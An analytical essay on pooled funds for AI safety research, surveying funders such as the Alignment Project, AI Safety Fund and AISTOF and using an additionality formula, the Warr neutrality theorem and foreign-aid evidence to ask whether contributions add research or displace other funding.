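# Pooled Funds for AI Safety Research: Do They Add Research or Displace Other Funding?

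## Pooled funds for AI safety research and who pays into them

A pooled fund combines money from several donors and grants it under one decision process. Charities, AI companies and governments have set up several such funds for AI safety research, and they keep inviting others to join. A typical request to a foundation or ministry is for £1 million towards a shared fund for alignment research. That would pay for two projects at the average grant size of the British-led Alignment Project, which is about £450,000. But it may not add two projects to the total, because another funder might have supported the same ones, or the donor might otherwise have spent the money on similar research.

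AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of it tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and some of it concerns monitoring, security or law. Alignment research is narrower. It is the study of how to build AI systems that act as people intend, without harmful side effects, and that stay under human control. This is close to the definition from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which thinks current training and control methods are probably not good enough for future systems.

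AI companies do much of the research on AI safety themselves. OpenAI, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, argues that companies have the advantage in research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, while outside researchers are well placed to do theoretical and exploratory work that may not fit any company's plans. Pooled funds mostly pay these outside researchers, who work at universities, nonprofits and a few government institutes. The grantees in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* include economists at Yale and MIT who study the rules and incentives around AI systems in use, and a Stanford group that wants to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict.

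### Kinds of fund

Funders use the word "fund" loosely. What matters to a donor is who decides where its money goes.

Donors to a pooled fund let its managers choose which projects to support. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded one such fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly with several donors' money. AISTOF has a staff of about one full-time person, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list from the online grant platform Manifund.

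Donors on a co-funding platform share a single application and evaluation process and split the cost of the grants they agree on, but each keeps control of its own money. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, works this way. Its first round included the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, two small funds and some individuals, and had a method for dividing the cost of projects that more than one of them wanted to fund. Habryka's team borrowed most of the design from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), an older platform whose organisers call it a "virtual fund" because it helps donors choose grants without first merging their money.

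A single-donor foundation does not need this coordination. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work, and nearly all of its money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is now looking for other donors who give more than $250,000 a year, so it is a little less of a single-donor foundation than it used to be.

Several funders can also issue a joint call for proposals without setting up a standing fund. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation offered up to $10 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and ARIA is a British government agency for ambitious research. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supported the call. Researchers submitted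 a single application, for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million depending on the tier. The announcement calls this a "research fund", but there was no standing pot for donors to pay into after the August deadline.

### The main pools

The UK government announced the Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs, in July 2025 with over £15 million in backing (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2025). The first sponsors were the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, the AI company Anthropic, the grantmaker Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, ARIA, and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder. Amazon's contribution was up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

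Six more sponsors joined in February 2026: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, AISTOF, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. They helped raise the total by £12 million, to £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the total. Apart from that sum and Amazon's credits, the sponsors have not published their individual contributions, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the £27 million is government money.

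UK AISI awarded the first 60 grants on the day it announced the new sponsors. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the UK government also promised a second round that summer, but it did not take place. Applications are now closed, and UK AISI says on its page *The Alignment Project* that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. It gives no reason for the change. This matters to donors because a pool can close to new applications, with no date for reopening, soon after growing by about four-fifths.

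The Alignment Project may not be a pooled fund in the strict sense. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, describes one list of criteria and one selection board. But some sponsors may add their own scoring, and only some accept applications from companies. UK AISI recommends four to six months for projects that it funds directly, against six to 24 months for the programme in general. Grant agreements are with "the funder(s)", and Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's share. These details suggest that the funders share a selection process but keep their money separate. Calling it a pooled fund still seems fair, because one board makes the funding decisions and OpenAI says its grant has no influence on the process. Before paying, a donor should still ask whether its £1 million would be combined with other funders'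 money or attached to particular projects, because the answer affects what it can later claim to have paid for.

The AI Safety Fund is the AI companies' own pool. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. That October they backed the fund together with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives its size as more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund until it announced its closure in June 2025, and the forum has managed the money directly since then. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025), published that December, lists 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million. Most of their projects concern biological and cyber risks or the testing of AI agents,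 so the round offered little to donors who want to fund alignment research in particular. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and concludes that the fund appears to be winding down.

Astralis Foundation, a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, is growing fast. Its pooled fund, Shared Horizons, draws on well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant. Unlike the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund, it takes no money from governments, the major AI companies or those companies' employees. An August 2026 job advertisement said Astralis had mobilised more than $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million. "Mobilised" may include grants that donors made directly on its advice. Little of the money goes to technical alignment work. Astralis concentrates on building up AI safety and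 governance expertise in Europe and Asia. Its autumn call with the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), set aside around $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI.

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, who then make their own grants. It also runs a private pool for people giving more than $100,000. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the pool raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Those organisations do communications and advocacy as well as research and engineering.

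AISTOF is the hardest of the pools to measure. It says it has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants since September 2023. Manifund's grants database puts AISTOF's giving at $47 million over the same years but itemises only 9% of that. For 2026 alone, Manifund has two figures, $25 million in the database and $40 million from private communications. Any estimate of AISTOF's size could therefore be wrong by half.

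Two pools that took small donations closed in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, the oldest of these pools, had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, according to EA Funds, the charity project that housed it. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and is looking for more. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund had more than 2,000 donors, who supplied over $3.5 million in grants, so a single £1 million donation would have exceeded the combined donations of several hundred of them.

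### How much money moves, and whose it is

The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026, and the funds' own figures for the Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund and the Frontier AI Fund. "Est." marks an estimate, a target or a partial count.

| Funder | Kind | 2025 | 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation with one main donor couple | $409m (est.) | $1bn (est.) | Several open calls |
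| OpenAI Foundation | Single foundation | $0 | $250m (est.) | No public list of AI resilience grants |
| Longview Philanthropy, all advice and funds | Adviser | $60m (est.) | $200m (est.) | Expanding |
| Frontier AI Fund, part of Longview | Pooled fund | $11.1m in nine months to September | No figure | Open above $100,000 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund | No figure | $100m (est.) | Expanding |
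| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Co-funding platform | $35m | $64m | Main round complete |
| Lightcone Commons | Co-funding platform | $0 | $45m (est.) | Second round due in December |
| AISTOF | Pooled fund | $15m (est.) | $40m (est.) | Active, no formal way to donate |
| Alignment Project | Pooled fund, with some separate purses | Over £15m pledged | Over £27m awarded | No second round in sight |
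| AI Safety Fund | Pooled fund | Over $5m | No new grants | Appears to be winding down |

Coefficient's $409 million combines two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Its own figure for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 is $351 million. Its $1 billion for 2026 is allocated to catastrophic risks as a whole. Longview's $200 million is a target from a recruitment page that no longer exists. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, lists "AI resilience" as one of three main programmes. This programme covers the safety of AI models, defence against pandemics and cyberattacks, and the effects of AI on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not named the recipients.

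Manifund's list also includes several smaller or more specialised funders. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across its areas of interest in 2026, Schmidt Sciences perhaps $20 million to AI safety, the training organisation BlueDot Impact about $11 million and Manifund itself about $8 million. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years through his own new fund.

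The 2026 figures on Manifund's list add up to roughly $1.85 billion, but that total overstates the field's funding because some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. AISTOF, itself a pooled fund, pays some of its grants through Manifund and also sponsors the Alignment Project, another pool. The Long-Term Future Fund sent most of its last few million dollars through Lightcone Commons.

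The same donors also support several of the funds. Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient's money, $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round, and about $5 million of the first round at Lightcone Commons. Tallinn pays for the other $34 million of the SFF round, pledged $10 million to Lightcone Commons, and helped start the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences sponsor both the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund. Pools in the strict sense are a small part of the total. The Alignment Project, at about $36 million using OpenAI's exchange rate, is less than a tenth of what Coefficient gave in 2025. So when a donor asks whether another funder would have paid for a project, the funder in question is quite often Coefficient.

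Much of this wealth may also rise and fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund founder Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz, the OpenAI Foundation and AI company staff who donate are all heavily exposed to the price of AI companies. He noted on 26 November that Anthropic had sold shares to the public since he first drafted his questions in October. One person he consulted guessed there was a more than 10% chance that AI companies would lose something like 80% of their value within two years. If that happened, a pool with a dozen such donors could lose most of them at once.

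### The global health funds

Pooling has a much longer history in global health. Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, began in 2000 to get vaccines to children in poorer countries. Its main backers are the Gates Foundation and rich-country governments, which in June 2025 pledged more than $9 billion for its next five years. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria followed in 2002. Governments supply more than nine-tenths of its money, and in 2022 its donors pledged $15.7 billion for three years. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began in 2022. It pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries, and it raised roughly $2 billion from governments and foundations in its first two years. Gavi and the Global Fund have been through enough cycles of pledges and grants for economists to study whether donor governments cut their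 other health aid in response, and whether recipient countries cut their own health budgets. No AI safety pool has a comparable record, since the oldest lasted nine years and gave away $35 million.

The comparison with Gavi and the Global Fund is useful but loose. Those funds mostly buy the delivery of things that already work, such as vaccines, bed nets and HIV drugs, and someone can count how many children were vaccinated. An alignment grant pays for research that may fail. The recipients also differ. Much of the health money goes to national governments, which can move their own tax revenue to roads or schools when foreign money arrives for clinics. A university group or small nonprofit has no tax revenue to move, but its other funders can move their money elsewhere.

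## How to calculate what a contribution adds

Take again a foundation that pays £1 million into a pooled fund, which spends it on two alignment projects. To estimate how much research the field has gained, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. That takes six terms:

- The baseline is what donors, other funders and researchers would have done without the contribution. Here it might include £400,000 in direct grants from the foundation to a university's alignment group.
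- Additionality is the research that exists because of the contribution and would not exist in the baseline, such as a theory project that every other funder had turned down.
- Displacement is any shift of existing money, researchers or attention that offsets part of the contribution. If one of the two teams hires its staff from another safety group, the other group's work shrinks.
- Crowding out is displacement in which other funders give less because of the contribution. A large foundation might drop a project from its list once the pool has paid for it.
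- Crowding in is the opposite. A grant from UK AISI might persuade a cautious donor that an unknown nonprofit is worth supporting too.
- Fungibility is the ease with which money given for one purpose frees other money for another. A nonprofit with a new grant for testing models can move its unrestricted money from testing to advocacy. AI safety donors call the result "funging".

British civil servants have long made this kind of comparison for housing and local growth schemes. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) gives the example of an area where employment rises from 8,000 to 20,000 jobs over ten years with a public scheme, but would have reached 15,000 without it. The scheme gets credit for 5,000 jobs, not 12,000. If employment would instead have fallen to 5,000, the scheme would get credit for 15,000. (The agency uses "baseline" for the starting figure of 8,000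 and "reference case" for what would have happened anyway, which is confusing for anyone who reads both literatures.) The government has since withdrawn the guide as no longer current, but its basic procedure of adjusting both the scheme's result and the reference case for knock-on effects, then subtracting the second from the first, is still good.

A contribution that adds no projects can still make work happen earlier or to a higher standard, and the agency counts both. At the standard discount rate in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising spending, £1,000 of benefit a year from now is worth £966 today. At that rate, bringing a £1 million project forward by a year is worth about £34,000. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years would value that year much more highly.

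### The formula

For a contribution C to a pooled fund:

added research value = C(1 − w)(1 − p)[(1 − k)(1 + g) − d]

The letters stand for:

- d, the share of C that the donor would have given to safety research anyway
- w, the share that other funders withdraw from the field in response
- p, the share that higher prices for the same work absorb
- k, the share that the fund spends on fees
- g, the gain from better allocation, for instance because the pool's evaluators know of better projects than the donor does

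The unit is a pound's worth of the research that the donor would have bought on its own at today's prices.

The square bracket compares the donor's two options. If the donor joins the pool, each pound loses k to fees and the rest buys research that is worth 1 + g times as much. If the donor stays out, it spends d of each pound on safety research directly. The two terms in front of the bracket shrink the difference to account for other funders' reactions and rising prices. If ten groups compete for the same few alignment researchers, for example, some of the new money just raises salaries. The Homes and Communities Agency notes that appraisers could in principle handle such price effects as part of displacement, but often have not.

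Take some invented values: C = £1 million, d = 0.4, w = 0.25, p = 0.2, k = 0.05 and g = 0.1.

- The pooled pound is worth 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045.
- Subtracting what the donor would have given anyway leaves 1.045 − 0.4 = 0.645.
- The reactions of funders and prices leave 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of that.
- The added research is worth £1 million × 0.6 × 0.645, or about £387,000.

The next table changes one of these values at a time.

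| Change to the invented values | Added research |
|---|---|
| None | £387,000 |
| The donor would have given nothing to safety research (d = 0) | £627,000 |
| Other funders withdraw nothing (w = 0) | £516,000 |
| Prices do not rise (p = 0) | £484,000 |
| The fund charges no fees (k = 0) | £420,000 |
| The pool chooses no better than the donor (g = 0) | £330,000 |
| The donor would have given all of it anyway (d = 1) | £27,000 |

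Donors tend to ask about fees first, because a fund can state them exactly. With these numbers, abolishing the fee adds £33,000, while finding a donor who would otherwise have given nothing to the field adds £240,000.

The last row shows a fully displaced gift. The gift only changes how the donor's money reaches researchers, so it adds the allocation gain minus the fees. It breaks even when (1 − k)(1 + g) = 1, or g = k/(1 − k). To break even, a pool that charges 5% has to choose projects about 5.3% better than the donor would have, and one that charges 10% has to choose projects about 11.1% better.

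The formula assumes that w and p are the same in the baseline as in the pool, which can matter a lot. The assumption is reasonable if the donor's own grants would have gone to much the same projects as the pool's. But suppose the donor is good at finding work that nobody else would fund, so that its direct grants cause no withdrawal, while the pool's grants still cause a withdrawal of 25%. The pooled million then produces £627,000 of research and the baseline £320,000, so the gain falls from £387,000 to £307,000. If the donor would have given the whole million directly, the baseline produces £800,000 and joining the pool reduces the field's research by £173,000.

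The formula also assumes that the donor's own grantmaking costs nothing. A foundation that would have spent 5% of the gift on its own staff should multiply d by 0.95, which raises the value of the fully displaced gift from £27,000 to £57,000.

The formula counts only safety research. With d = 0.4, the other £600,000 would have gone to something else, perhaps malaria nets, and the donor has to weigh that loss separately. This nearly always applies to a ministry because, as HM Treasury points out, most government proposals draw on departmental budgets fixed in advance, so a contribution to a pool takes money from something else the department would have done. Similarly, when a biologist leaves vaccine work for AI safety, vaccine research loses a scientist.

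The Homes and Communities Agency ranks the sources of evidence for choosing the values. The best is an investigation of the particular case, followed by figures from earlier evaluations, adjusted for the differences, and then default values whose choice the appraiser has thought about and explained. The agency calls default values used without such thought "not adequate". It also recommends testing how much the answer changes when the inputs change, and here it changes a great deal. A pessimist might choose d = 0.8, w = 0.5, p = 0.3, k = 0.1 and g = 0, and get £35,000. An optimist might choose d = 0.1, w = 0, p = 0.1, k = 0.05 and g = 0.2, and get £936,000. Neither set is absurd, and the formula is most useful for finding out which input people disagree about.

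### Why a contribution can change nothing

Economists have a theorem on how far donors to a public good offset one another's gifts. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, as published safety research does. An example with two donors shows how the theorem works.

Each donor has 100 to divide between a shared research fund and its own other spending. Each wants both, and tries to maximise its own other spending multiplied by the total in the fund. If donor A gives a and donor B gives b, A maximises (100 − a) × (a + b).

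A takes b as fixed and chooses a to maximise the product of 100 − a and a + b. Each pound A gives lowers the first number by one and raises the second by one, so their sum stays the same and their product is largest when they are equal. A therefore gives until 100 − a = a + b, and B gives until 100 − b = a + b. Together these conditions make a and b equal, so 100 = 3a. Each donor gives £33.3, and the fund holds £66.7.

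Now suppose a rule forces each donor to pay 10 into the fund, as a pledge that binds every member of a pool would. Each donor has 90 left, and the fund starts at 20. Each can still give more, and does so until 90 − a = 20 + a + b, where a and b are the two donors' voluntary gifts. The gifts are equal, so 70 = 3a, or 23.3 each. The fund holds 20 + 46.7 = 66.7, the same as before the rule, because each donor has cut its voluntary gift by the 10 it had to pay.

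A levy of 40 each has a different effect. Each donor has 60 left and the fund starts at 80. The same calculation gives a = −6.7, so the donors would like to take money out. Since they cannot, they give nothing more and the fund stays at 80. Both are better off than without the levy, scoring 60 × 80 = 4,800 instead of 66.7 × 66.7 = 4,444. When each donor decides alone, the research is underfunded even by the donors' own standards. They would do best by giving 50 each, which scores 5,000.

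In the last case, there is no levy and an outsider puts 30 into the fund. The two donors give until 100 − a = 30 + a + b, which again means 23.3 each. The fund reaches 76.7, which is 10 more than without the outsider's gift.

The table sets these cases beside the formula, with fees, price effects and the allocation gain all at zero.

| Case | Each donor's voluntary gift | Total fund | Change | Values in the formula |
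|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3 | 66.7 | | |
| Levy of 10 each | 23.3 | 66.7 | 0 | C = 20, d = 1 |
| Levy of 40 each | 0 | 80 | 13.3 | C = 80, d = 0.83 |
| Outsider gives 30 | 23.3 | 76.7 | 10 | C = 30, d = 0, w = 0.67 |

These results also follow from a simpler rule, which is that each donor's own spending equals the fund as long as both are giving. All the money therefore divides into three equal parts: A's spending, B's spending and the fund. With 200 in total, the fund is 66.7 whoever holds the money, and a small levy leaves it there because the total is still 200. The outsider raises the total to 230, so the fund rises to 76.7. With ten such donors there would be eleven equal parts, so an outsider's pound would add about 9p to the fund.

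*The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution* (Warr, 1983) proves the general result the same way. For anyone who gives a positive amount, the best level of private spending depends only on prices and the size of the public good. When everyone's budgets are added up, individual incomes cancel out and only total income matters. So moving money from one giver to another leaves the public good unchanged, even when their tastes differ. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extends the result and shows its limit. Small transfers among givers don't change the total, but larger ones change who gives and therefore the total. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) reviews later work and sets out the conditions under which a transfer has no effect on the total. Only existing givers can take part, and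 nobody can lose more than they were giving. The levy of 40 breaks the second condition, since each donor had been giving only 33.3.

The result can hold even when donors support different causes. Suppose one donor funds only alignment research, another funds only AI governance, and a third funds both. If money moves from the alignment donor to the governance donor, the first gives less to alignment and the second gives more to governance. The third can then shift some of its money from governance to alignment, restoring both totals. Faias and colleagues credit this version to Cornes and Itaya. A foundation as broad as Coefficient Giving could easily be the third donor. When there are several causes, the model also determines only the total for each cause, not who pays for what, so two donors can both be right that the other could have covered a given project.

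The theorem implies that a pooled fund made up of pledges from people who already support the field can grow large without the field growing. The pledges add something only where they exceed what the members were already giving, or where the money comes from new sources. This conclusion depends on the theorem's assumptions, and several of them look doubtful for AI safety.

### Donors who were giving nothing

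A third donor with the same tastes as the first two but only 50 to spend gives nothing, because the fund already holds 66.7 and moving money into it would lower the product of the two amounts. If a levy moves 10 from this donor to the fund, the original two respond as they did to the outsider, cutting their gifts by a total of 6.7, and the fund rises to 70.

Recruiting a government or company that has never paid for safety research avoids the problem of d but not of w. In this example, established donors offset two-thirds of the newcomer's money by giving less. This may still be acceptable to everyone. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler in which several people who give nothing each transfer a little money to one who does give. The giver then spends more on the public good, and if enough people take part, all of them can end up better off. No one would gain by making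 the transfer alone, so they have to act together.

### Donors who value giving itself

In the example, donors care about the size of the fund, not whose money is in it. Andreoni (1988) showed in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* that this assumption predicts the fraction of people who give will shrink to zero as the population grows. In reality, many people give to charity. AI safety fits the prediction a little better than most causes because a few very rich people supply most of the money, but the model does not explain the more than 2,000 donors to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund.

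Andreoni (1990) proposed in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* that people may also give out of guilt, sympathy or social pressure, or for the "warm glow" of having given. A levy or someone else's gift does not provide that feeling, so people do not cut their own gifts by its full amount.

If warm glow makes each donor count its own voluntary gift twice, A now maximises (100 − a) × (2a + b). Each donor gives 40 and the fund holds 80. With a levy of 10 each, A maximises (90 − a) × (20 + 2a + b), each donor gives another 32, and the fund holds 84. The levy collects 20 but adds only 4. Neutrality fails, as Andreoni argued, but donors still offset four-fifths of the levy even with quite strong warm glow. Evidence that warm glow exists therefore doesn't show that a contribution adds much.

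For a foundation, the equivalent of warm glow might be credit for a discovery or loyalty to a research agenda its own staff built. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking complain that "warm glow" has become a catch-all for reputation, habit, duty and guilt, motives that need not all respond to other people's money in the same way. They also treat foundations as a special case because many pay no tax. A household may feel that it has already paid for a government grant through its taxes, but an untaxed foundation has reason to cut back only if the other money has reduced the need.

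The laboratory evidence on warm glow conflicts. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, ran an experiment very close to the levy example. Economics undergraduates played in groups of three, each with seven tokens to keep or invest in a common pot. In one version, everyone had to invest at least two. Self-interested players would invest three tokens each in both versions, including any compulsory ones, but students in the compulsory version invested more than those in the other. On average, they offset 71.5% of the levy rather than all of it. Andreoni took this as a sign that people get some private benefit from giving.

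*Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) describes a more direct test by Crumpler and Grossman. The experimenters reduced their own donation to a charity by whatever the subject gave, so the charity received the same amount regardless. Still, 57% of the subjects gave.

*Why Do People Give* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) identifies a flaw in the usual design. If people give both for the warm glow and out of concern for the cause, the rate at which they cut back depends on how much others already give, so a single measurement cannot separate the two motives. The researchers measured the rate at a low and a high level of giving by others. People cut back less when others gave more, as the theory of mixed motives predicts, but warm glow was weak and concern for the cause explained most of the giving. A donor who uses one fixed value of w in the formula is therefore simplifying,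 because the right value may be lower in a well-funded part of the field than in a neglected one.

Warr's theorem may hold for a group's total giving without predicting how each member behaves. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, an experiment on the theorem, redistributed income within groups and found that total giving did not change, although individuals adjusted their giving by less than the theory predicts. This gives some support for using the theorem to estimate a field's total funding, but not for using it to predict what a particular foundation will do. Across laboratory experiments, de Wit and colleagues report an average cut in giving of 64 cents per compulsory dollar, while IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations*, a review for policymakers, finds little crowding out in data on real charities.

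### Donors who do not know what others give

The donors in the example react to the outsider's 30 because they know about it. If neither knows, each still gives 33.3 and the fund reaches 96.7, so the whole gift is additional. If only A knows, B still gives 33.3 and A gives until 100 − a = 30 + 33.3 + a. A therefore gives 18.3, and the fund reaches 81.7.

De Wit and colleagues think this kind of ignorance is normal, since donors know very little about how much government money a charity receives. AI safety donors are probably better informed because they are few and often in contact, but the public record of who gave what to the pools has large gaps. Keeping grants secret is still a poor way to make a contribution additional. It may only delay the offset, because donors who discover next year that a project already had money can cut back then. Funders who cannot see each other's grants may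 also pay for the same thing twice.

Ignorance can also lead to crowding in, because a donor who cannot judge a young research group may take another funder's grant as a sign of quality and so give to it too. In that case, w is negative in the formula. With w = −0.2 and the other invented values as before, the £1 million adds about £619,000.

### Projects that need a minimum sum

In the examples so far, every pound buys a little more research. Some projects are different, because a team cannot run an experiment on half the computing power it needs or hire a third of a research director.

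Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project costs £900,000 and is worthless unless fully funded. Two donors would each pay up to £600,000 to see it happen. If each expects the other to give nothing, neither gives, because £900,000 is more than the project is worth to either of them. But if each expects the other to pay £450,000, both are willing to pay the remaining £450,000. Whether the project is funded can therefore depend on what the donors expect of each other.

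Now suppose a pooled fund contributes £350,000. That leaves £550,000 to find, which either donor would pay alone rather than lose the project. If neither donor would have given anything without the pool, the contribution has brought about £900,000 of research, and w is about −1.6. If they would have split the cost anyway, the project would have happened without the pool. The contribution has then saved them £350,000 between them, and w is 1 unless they spend the saving on other safety research.

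The grant and the finished project look the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether the two donors had an agreement before the pool arrived, so a fund manager who wants to claim the £900,000 has to find that out before paying. Afterwards, each donor can truthfully say that it would not have paid for the project alone.

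## Whether the donors would have given the money anyway

Of the inputs in the formula, d, the share of a contribution that the donor would have given to safety research anyway, moved the result most. Nobody can observe it, because it depends on grants that the donor never made. But a donor's records can narrow the range, and a simple calculation tells us what to look for:

d = (B − R) / C

B is what the donor would have given to safety research if it had not joined the pool. R is what it gives to safety research outside the pool after joining, and C is its contribution to the pool.

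Suppose a foundation made £2 million of direct safety grants last year, and this year puts £1 million into a pool and makes £1.6 million of direct grants. If it would otherwise have repeated last year's £2 million, d is 0.4. If its safety grants would have kept growing by 20% a year, B is £2.4 million and d is 0.8. If it had already decided to cut them to £1.6 million, d is 0. R is known, so any disagreement about d is about B. The most useful document is therefore a budget or board paper from before the foundation was invited to join the pool.

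### Four kinds of donor

A government department with a fixed budget has to take its contribution from other spending, but d counts only the part taken from safety research. If a science ministry takes £1 million from its robotics programme, d is 0 because the loss falls on robotics research. If it takes the money from the grants budget of its own AI safety institute, d is close to 1. The records to ask for are those showing which budget line the money came from and what that line funded in the years before and after.

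Press releases are a poor substitute, because the same money can appear in several of them. The £27 million that the UK government announced for the Alignment Project in February 2026 includes the £15 million that UK AISI announced at the project's launch, so adding the two figures counts the £15 million twice and gives £42 million.

A foundation with a fixed payout won't change its total giving when it joins a pooled fund, so d depends on which of its programmes paid for the contribution. If the money came out of the AI programme's existing budget, d is probably near 1. If the board enlarged that budget to cover the contribution, d is lower. American private foundations have to list their grants in their tax returns, so an outsider can check whether a foundation's direct safety grants fell after it joined. Three-year averages are better for this comparison than single years, because one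 big multi-year grant can make a normal year look like a cut.

An AI company with its own safety team could have spent the money on its own researchers or on other outsiders, and companies rarely publish what their safety teams cost. Useful evidence would include the team's headcount and computing allowance before and after the gift, and whether any earlier grant programme for outsiders shrank. It also helps to know which department paid, since money from a communications budget would probably never have reached safety research otherwise, but money from the research budget might have.

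A newly rich donor has no grant history, but there may be other evidence of their plans, such as a public pledge, shares already in a charitable account, or letters to an adviser about which causes to support. An engineer who left an AI company with a fortune and had long worried about AI would probably have funded safety research by some route, so d may be high for any particular pool. For an entrepreneur who had no interest in the subject until the pool's staff explained it, d is near 0.

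If the records are not enough to determine d, it is better to apply the formula with both a high and a low value than to choose one.

### Evidence from foreign aid

Foreign aid is a good place to look for such shifts, because rich countries report their aid by donor, purpose and year. The Joep Lange Institute, in *Country Contributions to GPGHs* (2023), warned that without extra funding, new requests would probably make global health initiatives compete with other uses of aid. Some donors, including Britain, had already cut their aid budgets because of the economic effects of COVID-19. A health fund can therefore have a low d because its money is new to health, even if that money would otherwise have gone to schools or water supply.

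Pooling can also lower the total that donors give. In the 1990s some poor countries began asking donors to support the health sector as a whole instead of running separate projects, and to give the recipient government more control. Aid agencies call this a sector-wide approach. Critics feared "donor flight", in which donors who lost control over the money would give less.

*Do Sector Wide Approaches for health aid delivery lead to 'donor-flight'?* (Sweeney, Mortimer and Johnston, 2014) used data on 46 low-income countries from 1990 to 2009 to compare health aid in countries that adopted a sector-wide approach with health aid in countries that did not. Among 16 especially poor countries, adopters received significantly less. The reduction was 29.4%, according to a passage quoted in a critical letter to the journal, *Comment on the recently accepted manuscript* (Paul, Porignon and colleagues,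 2014).

Paul and colleagues had long experience with sector-wide approaches and clearly favour them. They accept the statistical methods and object to the data:

- The study treats each country as having the approach or not from a given year, though most donors take several years to change their procedures. Some of the biggest new donors, such as Gavi and the Global Fund, often did not take part at all.
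- It lists Burkina Faso, Madagascar and Mauritania as adopters when, in the letter writers' experience, they had no working arrangement at the time.
- It leaves out general budget support, which is aid that goes straight into a government's budget. In Mali the World Bank and the European Commission moved from health aid to budget support in the 2000s, and budget support came to about 40% of all aid to the country. Mali's health and social budgets then grew faster than the rest of state spending.

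The point about Mali is the most interesting one for estimating d. The statistics show two large donors leaving the health sector, although much of their money may still have reached clinics under another label. This could explain much of the 29.4%, but Paul and colleagues document it for only one country and do not rerun the analysis with budget support included. I think the direction of the finding is plausible and its size is unsettled.

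A donor who reacted like this to an AI safety pool would have a d above 1. Suppose it would have given £1 million directly but gives only £706,000 when a board it does not control makes the decisions. Then d is 1.42, and with the invented values used earlier for the other inputs, the field loses about £157,000 of research. The comparison is loose, though, because sector-wide approaches give control to the recipients of the money, whereas donors to an AI safety pool often choose the people who run it.

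Studies of whether gifts to multilateral funds replace a donor's own bilateral aid (aid that goes directly from one country to another) don't settle the matter either. In *The rise of multi-bi aid and the proliferation of trust funds*, Reinsberg, Michaelowa and Eichenauer looked at money that governments give to international organisations but restrict to a purpose they choose. This aid grew from nothing in the early 1990s to $19 billion in 2012. They conclude that it brings in additional money, but describe their statistical tests as simple ones meant to give a first idea.

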